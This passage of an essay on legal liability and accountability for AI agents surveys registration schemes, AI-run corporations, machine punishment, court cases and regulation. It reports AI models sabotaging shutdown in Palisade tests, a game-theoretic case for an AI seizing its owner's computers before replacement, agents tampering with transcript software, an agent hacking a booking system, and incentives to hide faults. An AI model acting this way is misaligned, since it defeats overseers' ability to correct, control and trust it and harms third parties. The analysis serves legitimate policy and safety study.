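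They would therefore also require agents to register. A registrar would check who or what was behind an agent and issue a title. An agent could not legally do business without a title, and a court could revoke it. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve agents without valid credentials, and a register could record which agent had created which, so that a copy would not start with a clean record. One version of the scheme would penalise only the agent that did the harm. Another would also penalise the agents that supervised it, though more lightly, and subject later agents from the same source to closer scrutiny.

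Unlike a fine, revoking a title can stop a dangerous agent from doing business even if the agent never anticipated the penalty. But it works only as long as others refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights are public. Leibo and colleagues also worry that poor people might sell their identity credentials to agents that need to pass as human, and suggest making the credentials non-transferable.

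A legal person is anything the law allows to hold certain rights or duties, such as a company, so an agent that held money and a title in its own name would be a legal person to that extent. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" that could pay for damage they caused, and experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious, so much of the dispute is about who would end up paying.

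### Property as something to forfeit

Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that some future AI systems should own property because this would make humans safer. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans by themselves.

Under present law, an AI system with its own goals would belong to a company. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would want to reprogram it, or switch it off and replace it, to get an overlap of 80 per cent. The system could not achieve its goals once it was off, so it would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening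 the system with punishment would add little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

They argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and because it would benefit the system only at people's expense. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A system might, for example, trade a cure for cancer for computing time to spend on its own goals. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to avoid conflict. Governments could then add further legal duties and enforce them, because an AI system would have something to lose.

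The argument depends heavily on how long the system expects to keep trading. Suppose it could gain 50 units by seizing its owner's computers today, or one unit a month by trading peacefully. If it expects to trade for ten years, trade would bring it 120 units, so seizing the computers is a bad idea. But if it expects a newer model to replace it in six months, trade would bring it only six units, and it would gain more by seizing the computers.

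People must also have something to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if these systems become better than people at every valuable task, they may still gain by concentrating on what they do best and leaving some tasks to people. That may be right, but the argument relies on game theory, and nobody can yet test it on the systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

### A company run by AI agents

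If models are replaced every few months, something else has to hold the property. In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run.

They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents are at the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them was responsible. With an A-corp, the arrangement would work like this:

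1. A person or business sets up the A-corp, and a public register records who owns it.
2. The owner gives a managing AI agent a secret digital key, which lets it spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts in its name.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect the network settings without changing them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100.
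4. Anyone doing business with one of these agents checks its token against the register. If the agent tries to exceed its permission, the transaction fails.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the key, the A-corp and its owner. The injured person can sue the A-corp, which cannot escape liability by blaming one of its agents.

In law, then, all the agents using one A-corp's credentials count as one, so nobody has to decide whether seventeen copies of an assistant are one agent or seventeen. But a fine will deter them only if they also share the goals it would set back. Otherwise, Betty could still misbehave at Anna's expense.

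Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to handle this because doing so serves its own goals. If it gives the master key to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend all the money. A manager whose goal is for users to get help, no matter which copy provides it, can safely share the key with an exact copy. If its goal is to provide the help itself, it should keep the key, because the copy would try to provide the help instead. In harder cases, the manager can start by granting a small permission. For example, a manager trying to book a flight to Istanbul might let an agent that prefers Copenhagen book the taxi to the airport. Managers will sometimes misjudge, but A-corps full of agents working against one another should run out of money and disappear, leaving the more unified ones.

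This avoids some difficult philosophy, but it is still a prediction about how agents would behave. A badly organised A-corp may also hurt many people before it goes bankrupt. Because accident victims cannot choose whom they deal with, Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to use A-corps and require businesses to check their credentials. Even if the managers judge one another poorly, investigators could still use the register to find a human owner. Shambaugh had no such register when an anonymous operator's agent attacked him.

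### Agents with too little money

A company could give its riskiest work to an AI agent with almost no money. If a false container weight helped to sink a ship, the victims could take the £10,000 in the AI freight agent's account but not the importer's warehouse. Critics of electronic personhood have long warned that it could shield people from liability in this way.

Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless give an A-corp's owners limited liability, so that owners normally risk only what they have invested. They see little point in making owners pay for harm the owners could not have prevented, and think the protection would encourage people to use A-corps. Owners would still be personally liable if they ordered the wrongdoing or carelessly created a harmful system. Courts can also make a company's owners pay if they underfunded it or used it to hide fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want judges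 to do this readily with A-corps. If that proved inadequate, they would accept unlimited liability.

These replies are sensible, but they put much of the burden back on human owners, and on victims, who would have to persuade a court to pursue those owners. A minimum fund would help, but someone would have to set the amount, and if it had to cover the worst possible accident, few small businesses could afford an agent. Insurance would provide the money more cheaply, but the agent would have little to lose unless a claim raised its own premiums.

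### Reasons to hide a fault

The freight agent can avoid the fine by declaring the true weight, or by lying about it and tampering with the port's records. If tampering reduces the chance of a fine from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves a cheating agent £2,400 on average. Raising the fine from £60,000 to £600,000 increases that saving to £24,000. An agent that has made an honest mistake would have the same reason to hide it. Heavy penalties are therefore safe only if the agent cannot alter the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents did tamper with the software behind their transcripts.

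An agent with something to lose might also resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat the survival of a copy as a kind of survival, but the models may just have been sensitive to the wording.

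Arbel and colleagues think A-corps could ease the problem, because an agent's property and contracts would outlast any one copy. A manager that identified with the A-corp would have less reason to resist a copy being switched off. But it would have strong reason to resist the closure of the A-corp, the heaviest penalty the law could impose on the company. They accept that individual copies may also care about their own survival.

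Another worry is that an agent could behave well until it was rich enough to get away with misbehaving. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp holds. A legal way to gain wealth would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to help stop one that turned on everyone else. These arguments assume that the courts remain stronger than the agents.

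### Convicting a machine

Some critics think that talk of penalties misdescribes machines, which have no fear or desires for a penalty to work on. Arbel and colleagues reply that they are describing behaviour. Even a bacterium changes course when it meets a toxin, and a fine can influence an agent if losing the money makes its task harder. This is a good defence of fines as incentives, but it does less to justify criminal punishment, which also condemns the offender.

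*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers whether a criminal court could convict an AI system. It begins with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin every week to buy something for an art exhibition from an illegal online market. In 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, which included ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned everything except the drugs. A prosecutor could have tried to hold the artists responsible, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call "Hard AI Crimes". In these cases, a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody can identify a person who acted with criminal intent or other criminal fault.

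Abbott and Sarch take punishing the machine in such a case more seriously than people who compare it to hitting a computer when it crashes. Criminal law already punishes companies, sometimes for failures in their procedures that nobody can trace to one employee, and it punishes some offences without requiring a guilty mind. A conviction would also express the public condemnation that *Robot Criminals* values. It might discourage other people from developing similar products, even if the system itself could not be deterred.

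They still decide against punishing AI systems, which would require radical changes to the law and might confuse people about what a guilty mind is. The penalties could also harm innocent people connected with the system, and treating a machine as an offender could be a step towards giving it rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, along with wider civil liability. One of their suggestions, according to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), is to designate a "responsible person" who would face liability for an AI system's crimes.

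That seems the better approach for present systems. Naming a person would also give a forum someone to question, which convicting the software would not. But, as with the officer's blank cheque, the person would need the power to refuse to use the system.

### What people want

Ordinary people are more willing than many lawyers to blame machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Ratings of how wrong the action was did not differ significantly between the three. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more. Ungless and colleagues report that participants thought the robot literally knew, though people in this and similar studies usually blamed humans more.

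Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked directly about punishment. They surveyed 3,315 Americans online, using stories about harm in medicine or war. The one responsible was an AI program, a robot or a person, and either worked alone or had a human supervisor. These are early results, from before ChatGPT existed. The average answers on a scale from 0 to 3 were:

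| Question | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible was it? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much punishment does it deserve? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware was it of what it did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted moderate punishment for machines they thought were barely aware of what they had done. They also held responsible the people and companies connected with the machines, including manufacturers, but they rated each party separately and did not have to divide the blame.

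Participants who read about a machine also answered questions on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89). They opposed letting it own assets (−0.96), without which a court would have nothing to take. They did think it could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). People who believed this more strongly did not want more punishment, but those who expected punishment to deter the machine or serve as retribution did. This suggests that people did not have reform in mind when they asked for punishment. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to match the American population, supported the findings.

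Ungless and colleagues compare these results with an older experiment in which a computer program gave people less than a fair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. People may therefore punish a machine in anger even if they would say in a survey that doing so is pointless. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response leaves victims feeling that nobody has dealt with the wrong. Their article is a review and a call for research, and they describe existing work on the question as scant.

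*Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) argues that the law should take this need for satisfaction seriously. If a driver injures a pedestrian and never thinks about it again while a charity pays for everything, the pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel wronged. If one gardening robot out of thousands learns to break windows instead of pruning bushes, and its makers can't explain why, Mulligan thinks the best answer to what caused the damage is the robot. He also argues that victims cannot choose to be satisfied by seeing someone else punished. If punishing robots turned out to help the people they had hurt, Mulligan would have an official body do it publicly.

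But the research that Mulligan cites gives only limited support to punishing robots. In one study, revenge satisfied people when the offender understood what it was for, and Mulligan concedes that a robot may not be able to show that understanding in a way people would value. Another study found that revenge can keep people dwelling on the injury. Victims also get satisfaction from telling their story in court, hearing a judge agree that someone wronged them, or receiving an apology. The mother in the paracetamol case could get all of these from a claim against the pharmacy chain. Mulligan also recognises that destroying a robot may punish an owner who did nothing wrong.

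The surveys cannot settle whether punishing machines would help. Participants read about imaginary accidents that had happened to other people, and nobody checked whether they felt better after a punishment. Their answers also cannot show that a machine deserves to be punished or that a penalty would change what it does. For a better test, researchers could follow people who had lost money or been hurt because of an AI agent. All of them would receive the same compensation, but some would also see a court condemn the company, and others would see the agent deleted. A year later, researchers could ask them whether they still felt wronged.

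## What the law demands of developers and deployers

A court can rule against a company only if somebody brings a legally recognised claim. In most countries an AI agent cannot own property, make contracts in its own right or be sued. Liability for what it does must therefore fall on a person or an organisation, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains.

The mother in the paracetamol case could claim that the pharmacy chain or the developer was careless, that one of them supplied a defective product, that the agent was acting on the chain's behalf, or that its advice was the chain's own statement. She would have to prove different things for each claim.

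### Carelessness

To win a negligence claim, a person generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. This can be fairly easy when the AI system gave its answer on a website the defendant runs.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the claim. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

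In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal accepted every point and awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to Air Canada.

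Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal didn't need any, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat and the correct policy was on the airline's website. Moffatt won compensation without learning why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether anyone had fixed it.

The mother would find it harder to sue the company that trained the model. She would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and the developer holds most of the evidence about testing and monitoring. It could also be hard to show that the harm was foreseeable, since Herbosch notes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what an AI system will produce. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable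 if they see the technology as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is.

Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts do not always have to understand a system's inner workings. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. Lior's example works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light. It would be much harder to identify when a chatbot went wrong over months of conversation with an unhappy teenager.

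### Defective products

In a strict product liability claim, the injured person must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, so the claim can resemble a negligence case.

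When the system is a chatbot, the parties may also dispute whether it is a product at all. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial companions, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle this and several similar cases. No court decided whether the design was defective.

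The cases against OpenAI have not gone much further. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and harmed them or their relatives by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco and finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

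Causation is likely to be a major dispute. Even with complete transcripts, a family may struggle to prove that the conversations caused a death, because suicide usually has several causes. When the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, the company argued in 2025 that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

State governments can avoid part of this problem, because a state suing over misleading statements generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints also cover the collection of children's data and cite the attack on Hugging Face (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. But the states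 are suing for the public, so a family may still need its own case to get compensation.

### Acting through an agent

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. The claimant must prove that the employee committed the wrong in the course of the job. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Like Ayres and Balkin, he worries that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing people with software.

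That is a strong argument about incentives, but the legal comparison is not exact. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. An employer is also normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, which again raises the question of whether software can be careless. A court can avoid the problem by treating the software's act as the company's own.

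The law on contracts is more straightforward. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the terms. An importer usually could not escape a freight booking by saying that only its software had agreed to it.

Deciding what an agent's job includes is harder. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If that person sued him, he could say that he had asked for a booking and never authorised a break-in. The claim would be stronger if he had seen the agent do something similar before.

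Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, claiming that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had delegated some of their traditional hiring work to it. In 2025 the judge let his age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The judge treated Workday, rather than its software, as the possible agent, so the court could hold the company liable without treating the software as a person.

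### A company's own words

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" could see an AI-generated summary that began with "Yes". The summary linked the publisher and a related company to subscription traps and to businesses they had no connection to. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search term.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

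Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May in a case brought by publishers. German law has long treated a conventional search engine as responsible for other people's web pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this limit did not apply, because Google's AI had written an answer in its own words that included claims not found in the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the statements were legally Google's own. The publishers did not have to prove fault. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were probably true, and it could not.

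Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. The summary also carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

Google also argued, much as the boiler firm had, that there was no danger of repetition. By the hearing, machine learning had changed the summary, and a newer version warned people not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court rejected this defence because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. It issued an interim order forbidding most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers had not asked for damages.

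This is one of the clearest decisions on whether correction is enough. The court accepted that the output had improved but wanted the company to face a consequence if the old statements came back.

The Munich ruling may not last, because Google plans to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, describes a Berlin decision from four days after the Munich ruling that treated AI search results as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions do not directly contradict each other. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points to related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are closer to Munich's view, and expects Germany's highest civil court to consider the issue in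 the Hamm case.

### Blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Companies might otherwise use this defence against many of these claims. The law covers everyone in the chain behind the boiler agent, including the model developer, the software firm and the housing association.

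AB 316 does not make any of them liable. They can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and another party's share of the fault. The software firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent closed the request on its own, but it could say that the association ignored its advice to have staff check heating requests. The law prevents a company from using a machine's independence as an excuse, but it does not settle whether Matthias's lift manufacturer should pay for something nobody could have predicted.

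Anita Srinivasan (2026) criticises the law for assuming a simple line from developer to deployer to user, and argues that policymakers should require systems for tracing what agents do. Shambaugh's experience supports this. The agent that attacked him had an anonymous operator. AB 316 would have stopped that operator from blaming the agent in court, but Shambaugh would first have needed to find out who the operator was.

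### Software that learns or needs an update

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

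A claimant under it has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It excludes a lost discount, a damaged reputation and discrimination, so Moffatt, the Munich publishers and Mobley could not have used these rules for their complaints.

If the mother lived in the EU, her child's injury would qualify under the directive, but the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a reader who was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The advice should have said minutes, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy chain could argue that a wrong dose is also just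 bad information. The mother could reply that the defect is in the software, which calculates a dose without asking which bottle she has. I think her argument is better because the software, unlike a newspaper, chose the advice for her, but no court has settled the point yet.

The directive is clearer about software that learns. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This largely answers Matthias's argument as far as compensation is concerned, although it does not make anyone morally to blame.

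Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect was within their control and came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a developer learns in March that its medicine agent confuses the two strengths, and doesn't release a fix. If the error causes a child to overdose in June, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent met every reasonable expectation when it went on sale. The directive does not require developers to supply updates, but they may have to pay damages if they don't. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

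The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

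Developers keep another defence in most of the EU. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under their control. Some AI companies will probably use this defence when a system's behaviour surprised everyone. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, which is a stricter test than what the company itself knew.

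### Duties to regulators

The EU's AI Act mainly creates duties to regulators. The Munich court noted that under the Act itself, an injured party can only complain to the authorities, though they keep any remedies available under other laws. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. If a provider has reason to think such a system breaks the rules, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also tell the organisations using the system and, if there is a risk to people, investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

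The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule addresses a problem in the boiler case, where retraining the agent and overwriting the old version might have destroyed the best evidence. A provider can still take an unsafe system offline and keep a copy.

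European legislators have postponed many of these rules, so the dates now differ considerably:

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Developers of general-purpose models must document them; for the most powerful models, they must also assess risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
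| Companies must disclose certain AI interactions and label some generated content | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Providers of high-risk systems must correct faults and report serious incidents | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two amounts normally applies, except for small companies. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have duties, such as monitoring the systems and suspending their use if they appear dangerous. A person affected by an important decision will be able to ask the deployer to explain what part the system played in it. An explanation may be more useful to a rejected job applicant than a fine paid to the state.

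### Before anyone is hurt

Some American states have begun to demand explanations before a model causes any harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with enormous amounts of computing power, and it places the heaviest duties on those earning more than $500 million a year. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

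Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking its published plan, but it still writes that plan itself. The law's definition of a critical incident depends largely on physical injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

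The federal government has relied more on informal pressure and existing powers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

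The government evidently had the power to impose a consequence, which many forums for AI lack. But in early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Under such an arrangement, a company can answer to officials while no one else can tell what standard it met or failed. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told developers to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the Force's warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

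Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more formal duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The largest developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Government could block dangerous training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry gets rules that serve its own interests. A rich company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. But Anthropic would face the restrictions too, and limiting them to the largest developers would protect smaller ones, at least until they grew. The charge is a reason to have people without a stake in the industry write the tests and publish the results,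 but it has no bearing on whether outside testing would prevent harm.

### How much developers should pay for

American officials who oppose new AI regulation have defended lawsuits as the alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That approach depends on existing law making them liable, which it may not do for AI agents. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has warned that nobody might be liable under current law when an agent does something criminal by human standards. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026), Rossini also identified essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

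Those developers are hard to hold liable, partly because of the problem of many hands. If every company behind an agent took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails even though the victim did nothing to cause the harm. A developer that has released a model's weights may not know who is using it. AB 316 doesn't solve these problems because it only removes a defence.

Lior thinks that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies whose hosting or deployment contributed to the harm should bear some too. This is most convincing for faults that only the developer can find or correct. For example, a small shop cannot retrain a model that tends to hack websites whenever a task is difficult. The argument is weaker if the shop gives a well-behaved model unlimited access to its customers' bank details.

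In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers.

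The main argument against strict liability is that it might drive useful products from the market. Grünecker worries that holding providers responsible for every generated answer would lead them to restrict too much. Schneier supports liability but acknowledges that it might make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable. He estimates that Google's search summaries produce 16,000 errors a second, assuming a 10 per cent error rate and more than five trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most errors also harm nobody, but even a tiny fraction of that number could lead to many lawsuits.

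Whether this fear is justified depends partly on whether a company can charge for the good its product does. Suppose an AI agent answers 400,000 questions about medicine a year. It prevents twenty overdoses that parents would have caused by guessing, and causes one that reasonable care could not have avoided. Strict liability makes the company pay £200,000 for the overdose it caused and gives it nothing for the twenty it prevented. If the agent is free and earns only £100,000 a year, the company may withdraw it, and more children would be hurt. If the company can charge an extra 50p a question, it can compensate the injured child and keep the service running.

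A negligence rule would keep the agent running but leave the family with the cost. A public compensation fund could pay the family without closing the service, but the company would then have less reason to look for new precautions. So neither the product's benefits nor the victim's loss is enough on its own to settle the argument.

The opposite problem arises when a possible disaster is larger than any company could pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, which already carries strict liability under American law. It argues that ordinary damages still deter too little. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 million.

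Noema proposes awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. If such a near miss has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, adding $9.5 billion to the damages would supply the missing $95 million of deterrence. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that state courts could drop that requirement for uninsurable risks.

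The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented disaster. If a court overestimated it tenfold, the award would be about ten times too high. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, which would rule out an enormous award for a minor accident. Requiring developers to reduce the risk beforehand seems more reliable than waiting to award damages after a near miss.

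### When the company has no money

A company can be legally answerable and still be unable to pay. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Under American law, bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company. Injured people and their families usually become unsecured creditors, who share with suppliers and others whatever is left after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. Suppose $12 million of a $32 million sale goes to those with priority, and the remaining creditors have valid claims worth $200 million. They would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. A settlement that the company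 had agreed to but not yet paid could shrink in the same way.

Insurance might cover some of the shortfall. A family might also sue the people who ran the business or a company that supplied the technology, but it would have to show that those defendants were themselves liable. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually tries to acquire them free of old claims. It can then take over the software and customers while the claims stay with what is left of the old company.

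Character.AI says its service will continue and users' data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Keeping children's conversations from the new owner protects the children's privacy. But the conversations may also be evidence of the messages the service sent to a child, so families with unresolved claims could lose their best record if the company deletes the conversations. The bankruptcy court could require an independent custodian to keep a sealed copy.

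The buyer could also make the service much safer for future users by retraining the model, improving its response to users in distress and testing the changes thoroughly. None of this would require the buyer to explain or pay for what happened under the previous owner.

Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring companies to carry insurance or set money aside before offering dangerous products. The EU directive allows member countries to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A levy on AI companies could fund compensation for a family in that position, but somebody would still have to preserve the records and question the people who made the decisions.

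## How remedies and standards shape each other

A company that buys a bankrupt rival's chatbot and retrains it can decide how the chatbot should behave from now on without deciding whether the previous owner did anything wrong. Lawyers also treat these questions separately, using the rules of liability to determine who wins a case and the rules of remedies to determine what the winner gets.

A court that thinks some conduct is forbidden will choose a different remedy from one that thinks the conduct is acceptable if somebody pays for the damage. Remedies also affect standards, because once a company has fixed a fault, whoever judges the next failure knows that a fix was possible. These effects are stronger for AI than for most products, because a developer can change a model several times between an injury and the trial.

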